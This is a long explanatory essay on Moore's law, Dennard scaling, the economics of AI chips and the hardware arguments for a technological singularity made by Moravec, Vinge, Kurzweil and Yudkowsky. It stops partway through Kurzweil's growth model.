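# Moore's Law in Arguments for a Technological Singularity and Expansion to the Stars

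## Moore's law, growth curves and the idea of a singularity

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on an affordable computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny electronic switches that make up processors and memories, so a chip with more of them can generally do more. Gordon Moore, a chemist who ran research at the American chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, described this pattern in 1965. From the 1970s on, a few writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, used the growth of computer power to argue, in different ways, that machines would before long match human minds and then speed up their own improvement. The supposed outcome is called the technological singularity, a point at which progress, driven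 by greater-than-human intelligence, becomes too fast or too strange to predict. Some of these writers expected intelligence to then spread into space.

### What Moore observed

The original claim was a narrow one about cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the same silicon and package. Past a certain number, so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again, so at any given time some number of components per chip minimizes the cost of each. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and reported that it had been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much, and 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for the trend. According to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated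 Circuits*, he drew his line through five points dated from 1959 to 1964. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for "at least ten years" and made no forecast beyond that.

Ten years later the forecast had held up well, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by source. Sixteen annual doublings since the first planar transistor of 1959 make a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The largest contribution, the remaining factor of about 100, came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface. This source was nearly used up, since the newest memory chips already packed their parts about as tightly as the lines allowed. Moore expected at most one more factor of four from it. Without it, he suggested, the doubling time would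 lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

That calculation shows that Moore's law, unlike the law of gravity, depends on engineers continuing to find improvements, such as better chip layouts. Several improvements, each with its own limit, multiplied together to produce a steady growth rate, and the rate changed when one of them ran out.

The name came from Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at the California Institute of Technology. According to the Computer History Museum, once the name had caught on, managers around the world had to deliver yearly breakthroughs in optics, materials and manufacturing to keep up with the projection. Mollick (2006) argues that firms turn predictions made from the law into production goals, and that meeting those goals makes the law look more valid. Mollick also thinks that the law's actual record does not quite match its glowing reputation.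 An industry that spends heavily to hit a target can keep hitting it for a long time, but only while the target is physically possible and worth the money, and both conditions matter to anyone who wants to extend the trend by half a century.

### Three quantities with one name

Moore (1995) remarked in *Lithography and the future of Moore's law* that the term "Moore's law" had come to cover almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on semi-log paper. Each equal step up on such paper multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so steady doubling looks straight. People confuse three quantities in particular.

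In the strict sense, Moore's law describes only *transistor count*, the number of transistors on a chip. Intel's press kit *Moore's Law* adds the condition that the doubling comes "with minimal rise in cost", so its definition still includes cost, as Moore's did in 1965.

*Processor speed* is the rate at which a chip executes instructions. For years manufacturers advertised it as clock speed, in cycles per second. In 1975 David House, an Intel executive, reasoned that more and faster transistors would double performance about every 18 months, a figure people still misattribute to Moore. Clock speeds stopped climbing around 2005, when chips became too hot, but transistor counts kept rising. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski said in his talk *Web Design* (2014) that Moore's law still technically held, but no longer in spirit.

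*Price-performance* is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, for example operations per second per 1,000 dollars. People now often state Moore's law in this form, as Lifeboat News' *Moore's Law, Wright's Law, and the Countdown to Exponential Space* (2019) notes. This form also matters most to arguments about machine minds, because a researcher who wants to imitate a brain needs to know how much computing the budget will cover. But price-performance can improve while clock speeds stand still, and transistor counts can rise without making a given program any faster, so progress in one of the three measures doesn't prove progress in the others.

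### Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. With a starting amount x₀ and a doubling time T, the formula is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, or about a thousand. Thirty multiply it by 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824, or about a billion. The billionfold gain takes sixty years if the quantity doubles every two years, but only thirty if it doubles every year. A writer who switches from transistor count to a faster-growing measure can therefore bring a forecast forward by thirty years without noticing.

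Logistic growth, or an S-curve, has a ceiling K:

x(t) = K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/T))

While x is far below K, it doubles in nearly the same time T as before. As x nears K, its growth falls toward zero.

In hyperbolic growth the doubling time itself keeps shrinking:

x(t) = C / (t* − t)

Here C is a constant and t* is a fixed date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings fit into the time before t*, and at t* the formula divides by zero.

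All three curves in the table start at 1. The exponential and logistic curves have a doubling time of 1, the logistic ceiling is 100, and the hyperbolic curve has C = 10 and t* = 10.

| Time | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 1.67 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 5 |
| 9 | 512 | 83.8 | 10 |
| 9.999 | 1,023 | 91.2 | 10,000 |
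| 10 | 1,024 | 91.2 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic curve is the slowest of the three for most of the run. Its first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5 and the next 1.25, and it overtakes the exponential only in the last hundredth of a unit. It is the only one of the three that reaches infinity at a finite date. Since no physical quantity can become infinite, a hyperbolic formula that fits the past must fail before t*, and the fit does not show what happens instead.

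A more practical difficulty is that the other two columns are nearly identical in their early rows. At time 2 the exponential is at 4 and the logistic at 3.9, and no realistic set of measurements would tell them apart. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, tells of a lake owner who goes on holiday while lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water. Seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase, the pads have covered the lake and killed the fish. The parable is a fair warning about how late exponential growth becomes visible. The science journalist Adam Becker, whose book *More Everything Forever* is the subject of Undark's *A Skeptical Look at Grand Designs for the Future* (2025), replies that the growth also ends once the lake is full. Lily pads follow an S-curve, and the owner could have worked out the ceiling by measuring the lake,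 but a technology's ceiling is much harder to see in advance.

Cegłowski gives the example of aviation. Airliners flew at 170 kilometres an hour in the 1920s, 333 in the 1930s, 480 in the 1940s and nearly 1,000 by the end of the 1950s. A chart from the period showed transport speed rising exponentially, apparently towards interstellar travel. But in 2014 the newest Boeing flew slightly slower than its 1950s predecessor. Faster flight was physically possible, since engineers had already flown large aircraft at three times the speed of sound. However, faster planes cost too much and made too much noise, and few passengers needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six.

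### What "singularity" has meant

In mathematics, a function has a singularity where it stops having a finite value, as 1/x does at x = 0. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole. Its use for human history goes back to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his late friend John von Neumann, a fellow mathematician and computing pioneer. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Later writers, including Kurzweil, print the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of their conversation. It mentions neither chips, which hardly existed at the time, nor intelligent machines.

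Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, used the word for the event that follows when technology creates greater-than-human intelligence. He thought von Neumann had probably meant only normal progress, which by itself would bring no more than "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Vinge listed four ways to create greater-than-human intelligence: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He based his forecast that it would arrive within thirty years on the steady improvement of hardware, although by his own account only the first three routes depend on hardware.

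Kurzweil describes the singularity as a period in which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, as people merge with their machines. He expects it to result from a broad and steady acceleration, seen most clearly in the price-performance of computing. He illustrates the word "singularity" with the graph of 1/x, a hyperbola, but the growth he describes is exponential, and he concedes that "the growth rates remain finite, although extraordinarily large". Growth also remains finite in the "double exponential" he finds in computing, where the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. The mathematics therefore does not set a date for the singularity or for the "knee of the curve", where Kurzweil thinks growth turns explosive. Redrawing an exponential on a different vertical scale moves the knee to a different year.

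*The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016) argues that one idea underlies the various accounts of a singularity, and finds acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence in every careful account. But the accounts it surveys use quite different measures of acceleration, including intelligence, computations per dollar and economic output. Evidence about chips bears directly on only some of these.

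Yudkowsky (2007) gave the clearest classification of views on the singularity in a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI. He divided them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The *Accelerating Change* school, with Kurzweil as its leading figure, starts from the idea that technological advances speed up further advances. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. This claim depends on Moore's law or something very like it.

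The core claim of Vinge's *Event Horizon* school is that minds above the human level will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody less intelligent can predict what those minds will do. A hardware trend may help to estimate when such minds will appear, but the claim itself is about what a limited mind can foresee.

Yudkowsky placed himself in the *Intelligence Explosion* school, along with the statistician I. J. Good. The school holds that people have made all technology with their intelligence, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, though progress need not follow a smooth curve. The argument depends on how much further improvement each gain in intelligence produces, not on transistor counts doubling every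 two years.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to conflict. Extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 contradicts the Event Horizon, because that future should be unpredictable. It also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion, because progress should by then be much faster than human engineers ever managed. If he is right, and his logic is hard to fault, Moore's law can at most help to date the arrival of such machines, but not what they do afterwards.

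### Five steps from chips to the stars

Joined end to end, the claims of these writers make a chain of five steps:

1. The trend continues. A fixed sum of money buys ever more computation for decades to come, on silicon or on whatever replaces it.
2. Hardware becomes mind. Computers reach hardware parity, the point at which they perform as many useful operations per second as a human brain is estimated to, and human-level intelligence follows.
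3. Minds speed up hardware. Intelligent machines design better chips and better machines, and progress runs away in what Good called an intelligence explosion.
4. The gains spread. Engines, energy supply, materials and manufacturing begin to improve at something like the pace of computing.
5. Civilisation expands into space, first through the solar system and then to other stars.

Critics object that this argument assumes progress in chips will lead, step by step, to the stars. The record of steady doubling covers only the first step, chips, and each later step needs its own evidence. For example, chips improve when their parts shrink, but *"Permission to believe" in a Moore's Law for space launch*, in The Space Review, finds no obvious counterpart in rocketry. Becker complains more broadly that faith in Moore's law is part of a badly thought-out commitment to endless growth.

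Few proponents assert every step. Kurzweil comes closest, since in his last historical epoch intelligence spreads from Earth and saturates the matter and energy of the universe. Vinge defends the first three steps, but he thought writers could no longer see far enough past the singularity to foresee even an interplanetary empire. He also thought the argument might fail if brains computed far more than most researchers believed. Hardware would then level off, because people could not automate the design work that further improvement required. On that view, the first and third steps depend on each other. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* allows that some minds may pass beyond our horizon, but still expects them to obey physical law and so never to travel faster than light.

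Anyone who defends the whole chain needs all five steps to hold. If each has an 80 percent chance once the ones before it have held, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The conclusion could still be true if a step failed, since there may be other ways to reach it. Biologists might raise human intelligence without faster chips, and human engineers might build better spacecraft without superhuman help.

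## How shrinking transistors sped up computers, and what took over when that slowed

For about thirty years, computers became faster and cheaper mostly because engineers made transistors smaller. A smaller transistor takes up less of the chip, switches faster and uses less energy. The gains in speed and energy use largely ended around 2005. Computing power has kept growing since then for other reasons. Each has its own limits, so anyone who extends the trend by decades needs to know what those reasons are.

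### What shrinking a transistor does

In a transistor, current flows through a short channel of silicon when the voltage on a nearby electrode, the gate, rises above a threshold. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. If engineers shorten only the channel, the gate can no longer shut off the current properly.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, described a way round this problem. The group, which worked at IBM, shrank every dimension by the same factor k, including the thickness of the insulator. They also lowered the voltages by k, and raised by k the concentration of the impurity atoms that control how silicon conducts. The consequences follow step by step:

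1. Voltage and distance both fall by k, so the electric field stays the same and electrons move at the same speed.
2. The current I through each transistor falls by k.
3. Capacitance, the charge a part stores per volt, depends on the part's area divided by the thickness of its insulator. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so the capacitance C falls by k.
4. The delay of a circuit is the time the current needs to move that charge, or VC/I, where V is the voltage. It changes by (1/k)(1/k)/(1/k) = 1/k, so the circuit runs k times as fast.
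5. Power is voltage times current, so each circuit uses 1/k² as much.
6. Each circuit also takes up 1/k² of the area, so the power per unit of area does not change.

Engineers call this rule Dennard scaling. The table shows the results for k = 1.4 and k = 5. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical step between chip generations.

| Quantity | Change | k = 1.4 | k = 5 |
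|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions, voltage, current | 1/k | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Power per circuit | 1/k² | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Circuits per unit of area | k² | 1.96 | 25 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each generation therefore fit twice as many circuits on a chip of the same size, and each circuit ran 1.4 times as fast. The chip could do almost three times the computation with the same electricity and at about the same cost.

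Dennard's group tested the rule with k = 5. They built some transistors with insulators 100 nanometres thick and others with insulators 20 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). After they rescaled voltage and current by a factor of five, the two sets of measurements nearly matched. The group attributed the close match partly to luck, because they did not know the channels' exact length.

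The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have kept doubling for decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip that gives off more and more heat eventually melts. This is true of chips whose transistors all switch at ever higher speeds, but chipmakers later found that they could keep adding transistors without Dennard scaling if they gave up most of the gain in speed.

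Chipmakers never followed Dennard's scaling rule exactly. In *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), Horowitz, Alon and colleagues reviewed twenty years of microprocessors. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, makers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts so that new chips would work with existing equipment. This was possible because they had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth of the power. After that, voltage fell in step with size, but designers were also doubling clock speed with each generation, partly by cutting the work of each instruction into shorter stages. Dennard's rule allowed a factor of only 1.4. Heat per unit of area rose thirtyfold. So some of the rise in clock speeds in the 1990s came from letting chips run hotter, which could not have continued even if transistors had gone on shrinking perfectly.

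### Why clock speeds stalled

Dennard scaling requires the voltage to keep falling, but lowering a transistor's threshold voltage increases the current it leaks when it is off. This leakage occurs because some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross the channel anyway. At room temperature, even an ideal transistor leaks ten times as much for every 60 millivolts by which engineers lower its threshold. The scaled-down transistor of 1974 had a threshold of about 0.4 volts. Halving that would multiply its leakage by about 2,000.

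The figure of 60 millivolts depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor does not lower it. Dennard and colleagues recognized this in 1974. They considered dividing the chip's absolute temperature by the factor k, but found that electrons would then move more easily and upset the rest of the calculation. For k = 5, the computer would also have had to run at about −213 °C.

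A transistor switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above the threshold, so once the threshold stopped falling, the supply voltage stopped falling too. Horowitz and colleagues date the change to the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s. A lower threshold increases leakage, but designers accept a fair amount of it because a lower threshold also allows a lower supply voltage. Total power is lowest when leakage power is around 30 percent of switching power. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, explains that current also began to leak straight through the insulator under the gate, which had shrunk to a thickness of several atoms.

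The National Research Council's formula gives power per unit of area as the number of circuits per unit of area, times the capacitance of each, times the clock speed, times the voltage squared. Under Dennard scaling, each generation multiplies this by k² · (1/k) · k · (1/k²) = 1, so heat per unit of area stays constant. If the voltage stays the same, the last factor drops out and heat per unit of area rises by a factor of k², doubling with every generation. If the clock speed also stays the same, the factor is k, a rise of 40 percent. Even a chip that runs no faster therefore gives off more heat, unless some of it is idle.

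In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have been awkward to cool. In its roadmap, the industry had at first predicted 10-gigahertz processors for the 45-nanometre generation, but the actual ones ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Markov attributes such errors to forecasters who counted on solutions long before anyone had developed them.

Chipmakers turned instead to putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. The power a core uses grows with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and a slower core can run at a lower voltage. Two cores that each run at half speed and 80 percent of the voltage can do the work of one full-speed core on 2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 64 percent of the power, but only if the work can be divided between them. If a tenth of a program must run in sequence, sixteen cores speed it up only 6.4 times, and no number of cores can speed it up more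 than tenfold. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, is why the change helped scientific simulations a lot but word processors only a little.

Heat also limits how many of a chip's transistors can work at once. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon, and Markov reported in 2014 that it would soon make up 99 percent of a chip. It hasn't reached that share, partly because chipmakers accepted far more heat. Chips at the time used 0.1 to 100 watts, according to Markov. A single AI chip now uses around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Most of the recent figures below come from its databases.

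### Light, wires and the price of factories

Transistor counts kept rising after 2005, but each further step took more effort and money. Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto the silicon, and a lens cannot focus light to a spot much smaller than half its wavelength. For the 193-nanometre lasers the industry long used, the limit with the best lenses is 69 nanometres. Makers still used these lasers to print the 45-, 22- and even 14-nanometre generations. They distorted the masks so that the blurred image came out in the right shape, and they printed dense layers in several passes, though each extra pass added to the cost. Since 2019 the most advanced factories have also used extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines.

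Wires have proved harder to improve than transistors. When a wire shrinks by a factor of k in every direction, its resistance rises by k and its capacitance falls by k, so a signal takes as long as before to travel along it, while the transistors at either end become k times as fast. If the wire still has to cross the whole chip, its delay grows by k², because it gets thinner without getting shorter. The 1974 paper included this problem, and in 1995 an Intel researcher called wiring the real limit on fast chips. Chipmakers responded by stacking more layers of wire, from four in 2000 to sixteen about a decade later, with thick, fast wires for long distances. They also added circuits that boost signals along the way. By 2014 these circuits made up 50 to 80 percent of the logic gates on high-performance chips, according to Markov. Many of the extra transistors that Moore's law delivered were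 therefore only relaying signals.

Chip factories have also become more expensive. Under Moore's second law, or Rock's law after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a new factory doubles about every four years. The actual rise has been slower. An advanced factory cost a little over $1 billion in the mid-1990s and costs around $20 billion in the mid-2020s, a doubling about every seven years. Doubling every four years would have brought the cost to almost $200 billion. Still, the increase has driven most firms out. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips of the early 2000s, and today only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and Intel do. Transistors need not become more expensive if each new factory makes enough more of them. But the rising cost of factories does mean that fewer and fewer buyers must pay for each step, and that the industry can stop for financial reasons well before it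 reaches physical limits.

### Chip making in 2026

TSMC began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation at the end of 2025, and Intel and Samsung have comparable processes. The name is a marketing label, since nothing on the chip measures 2 nanometres. Transistors have also changed shape since Dennard's day, when they were flat and the gate lay on top of the channel. From the early 2010s, manufacturers stood the channel up as a fin, with the gate around three sides, and in the 2-nanometre generation the gate surrounds the channel completely. Each change gave the gate more control over the current and so reduced leakage.

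Gains in transistor density have become small. TSMC says its 2-nanometre generation is about 15 percent denser, for a typical mix of circuits, than the previous one, which arrived three years earlier. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip of fixed size every two years would have increased density by a factor of 2.8 over the same period. Logic circuits still shrink, but the memory cells that store data on the processor barely shrank between the 5- and 3-nanometre generations.

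Makers have compensated by using more silicon. Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used AI chips, put 15.3 billion transistors on its P100 chip in 2016. Its Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years, almost exactly Moore's rate. But Blackwell consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package. Each piece has 104 billion transistors, and counting only one gives a doubling time of 2.9 years. Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, gave a similar figure in 2023, when he said that the doubling now took closer to three years. Whether the strict form of Moore's law still holds therefore depends on what counts as one chip.

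Moore's Law was originally about the cost per component, which may now be rising. A new generation makes transistors cheaper only if the price of a finished wafer, the disc of silicon that holds many chips, rises by a smaller percentage than transistor density. Chip makers don't publish their prices, but press reports in 2025 put a 2-nanometre wafer at about $30,000, compared with about $20,000 for the previous generation. If those figures are right, the price rose by 50 percent for 15 percent more density, making each transistor about 30 percent more expensive. Buyers may still find the new transistors worthwhile because they use less electricity.

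### How AI chips kept improving

Computing for AI grew throughout this slowdown because the work suits many slow processors better than one fast one. Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a billion separate multiplications, and a machine can do nearly all of them at once. Graphics processors, or GPUs, already contained thousands of small arithmetic units for drawing images, and AI researchers adopted them for neural networks.

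Designers then built circuits that only multiply matrices. Such a circuit fetches a number once and uses it many times, which saves much of the time and energy that an ordinary processor spends on reading instructions and moving data. Markov cites earlier specialised circuits that simulated biological molecules a hundred times faster and decoded video 500 times more efficiently. However, a specialised chip may be useless for a new algorithm.

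Lower precision also made chips faster. Scientific software often stores each number in 32 or 64 bits, but neural networks can work with much rougher arithmetic. Halving the number of bits generally doubles the operations a chip can do per second. Epoch AI reports that the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and that most of the easy gains had gone by 2025.

Two Nvidia chips show how much each source of improvement contributed. The H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as the P100 of 2016 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so it did about a hundred times as much computation. It had 80 billion transistors, 5.2 times as many as the P100. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gave another factor of two. The remaining factor of about ten came mainly from the matrix circuits, and a little came from a higher clock speed. Measured in doublings, the additional transistors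 account for slightly more than a third of the improvement. This split is rough because the sources depend on one another. Smaller transistors use less energy per switch even at a constant voltage, and without them the matrix circuits would have overheated.

The 2022 chip cost six times as much as the 2016 chip but had only 5.2 times as many transistors, so a dollar bought slightly fewer of them. The whole seventeenfold gain in price-performance came from using transistors better. The cost of making a transistor may still have fallen, since part of the price pays for memory and for Nvidia's profit, but the buyer's price determines how much computing a research budget covers.

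### How much of the growth is money

Computing power for AI has increased partly because chips have improved and partly because buyers are purchasing more of them. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the combined power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

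A separate analysis by Epoch AI makes it possible to divide this growth into money and technology. It covers 24 types of chip, with spending in constant 2025 dollars. Its measure of performance multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so that a chip gets no credit merely for using shorter numbers. Adding up the quarterly figures gives the following:

| Year | Spending on AI chips (billions) | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing sold |
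|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 | | | |
| 2024 | $120 | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

Over the two years, the computing power sold grew about twelvefold. Spending grew fivefold and performance per dollar 2.35-fold, so higher spending accounts for about two thirds of the doublings. In 2024 nearly all the growth came from higher spending, because most buyers were still getting the H100. In 2025 better chips contributed more than half, as buyers moved to Blackwell. But Nvidia makes Blackwell on a refined version of the same 4-nanometre process as the H100, so smaller transistors contributed very little to the largest jump in performance per dollar in these data.

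Performance per dollar has risen by an average of 49 percent a year since 2023, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 percent. Since the early 2010s, it has risen 32 percent a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. If the amount of computing sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 49 percent more each year, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. These estimates use peak speeds from specification sheets, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that real performance can fall short of them. Most of its sales figures are uncertain by about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

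By other measures too, computing power has grown more from higher spending than from cheaper computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computation accounts for only the remaining factor of 1.4. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that shipments of Google's own AI chips doubled in computing power in the third quarter of 2026, but the number of chips rose by 65 percent, so each chip was only about 1.2 times as powerful on average.

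However, price-performance for a particular kind of work can improve faster than the standard figures show. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, rose 4.6-fold, while the count of 8-bit operations rose only 2.6-fold. A likely reason is that agents must constantly read long records of their earlier steps, so they benefit from faster memory and faster links between chips, which a count of operations leaves out. If so, this gain also came from design.

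Electricity use has to grow almost as fast as spending. The energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every 2.7 years, much slower than the growth in computing power. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew around fourfold a year. More efficient chips contributed only a factor of about 1.3 a year. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. A data centre needs about twice the power of its chips alone, because of cooling and other equipment.

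Spending by the large cloud companies on buildings and equipment has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Epoch AI expects present trends to continue through 2030, so the limit may not be close, but spending cannot grow this fast indefinitely. If spending on AI chips grew 1.7-fold a year for ten years from its 2025 level, it would reach nearly $40 trillion, about a third of world output in 2025. Suppliers would need to build power plants and chip factories at the same rate, and shortages of memory chips were already holding back production in late 2025.

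AI companies also have to repeat this spending. The median time between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. A company that stops buying new chips soon falls behind, even though its old ones still work.

If spending levelled off, the computing power sold each year would double every 1.7 to 2.5 years instead of every nine months. That would still be fast, and close to the pace people associate with Moore's law. But the nine-month doubling depends largely on rising investment, so it is a mistake to extend it for decades as if it came from engineering progress alone.

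### Who was right about the end

Defenders of the trend have a good reply to talk of limits: experts have predicted its end before. Moravec describes two such predictions, from the mid-1970s and 1996, and both proved wrong. The record since then supports him. The commercial transistor that Dennard's group started from had a channel about 5 micrometres long. By the mid-1990s the typical feature was a tenth of that, so about a hundred times as many transistors fitted into the same area. Transistors kept shrinking for another two decades, including several generations that had seemed impossible because of the wavelength of the light used to make them.

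These false alarms are good evidence that engineers get around particular obstacles that outsiders, and often the engineers themselves, consider insurmountable. They are weaker evidence that every measure of progress will continue, because some warnings did come true. It helps to separate the three quantities that are called Moore's law.

The pessimists were right about processor speed. The 1974 paper identified the leakage that would stop the voltage from falling and the wires that would fail to keep up, about thirty years before they became the main problem. Horowitz and colleagues were right in 2005 that designers could no longer rely on smaller transistors to solve their power problems. The optimistic forecast of 10 gigahertz was wrong. Clock speeds have risen only modestly since, and most of the best desktop processors now peak at around 6 gigahertz.

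Growth in transistor counts has slowed, as Moore predicted in 1975 and others did later, but nobody who predicted a halt has been right so far. The count for a single piece of silicon now takes about three years to double. Some related warnings went too far, such as the claim by executives at Microsoft and IBM, mentioned by Markov, that the era of multicore processors was over. Server processors with more than a hundred cores are now ordinary products.

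Price-performance has done best, although the cost of a transistor has stopped falling as it used to. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead in 2022 and said that people should no longer expect chips to get cheaper. He was right about prices. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's 2025 GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch. But it is about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys some 37 times as much computation.

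This fits Kurzweil's view that a new technology takes over whenever an old one stalls. But the replacements differ in how much further they can improve. Designers can probably keep finding better layouts for some time, whereas a chip that already works with 4-bit numbers can halve its precision only twice more before reaching a single bit.

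## From one chip trend to a law of accelerating returns

Moore had only a few years of data, all on integrated circuits. Later writers who wanted to forecast a whole century measured computation per dollar instead of components per chip, and extended the trend back to machines without chips and forward to devices nobody had built. Kurzweil eventually applied it to technology as a whole and to biological evolution.

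### Moravec's chart

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) wanted to know when $1,000 would buy enough computing to match a brain, so he plotted the computing power per $1,000 of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. Steady doubling would give a straight line on his logarithmic scale, but the points curve upward. By his figures, mechanical and electromechanical calculators became a thousand times faster than hand calculation between 1900 and 1940, a doubling every four years. The next forty years brought a millionfold gain, a doubling every two years. The doubling time then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s.

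Moravec attributed this to computers having begun to help build their successors. Cheap workstations replaced chip designers' drafting boards, software took over more of the design work, and the time to bring a new generation to market fell from two years to less than nine months. He saw no sign of a slowdown and thought the pace could last another three decades, long enough for computers to reach, in the 2020s, his estimate of a brain's computing power.

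The points on the chart are measurements, though some are rough. Moravec inferred the next three decades, and supported the inference by naming devices that might replace ordinary transistors. By his account, single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which exploit the wave nature of electrons, would work at room temperature once engineers shrank them to about 10 nanometres, and could give chips a thousand times the density of those made in 1998. Chip makers have since reached comparable dimensions with ordinary transistors, and no commercial processor uses either device for its logic.

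### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil introduced the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) is the fullest short statement of it. He argues that an evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to create the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. He counts both biological evolution and technology as such processes.

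His main evidence is a chart, much like Moravec's, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It covers five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

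Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. He argues that as one technology approaches its limits, engineers and investors turn to another, and the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

He also offers a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that better computers add to knowledge faster:

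V = aW  and  dW/dt = bV

Here a and b are constants. Together the equations give dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil adds spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially at a rate g. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V. If N = e^(gt), the solution is

W = W₀ · exp[(ab/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

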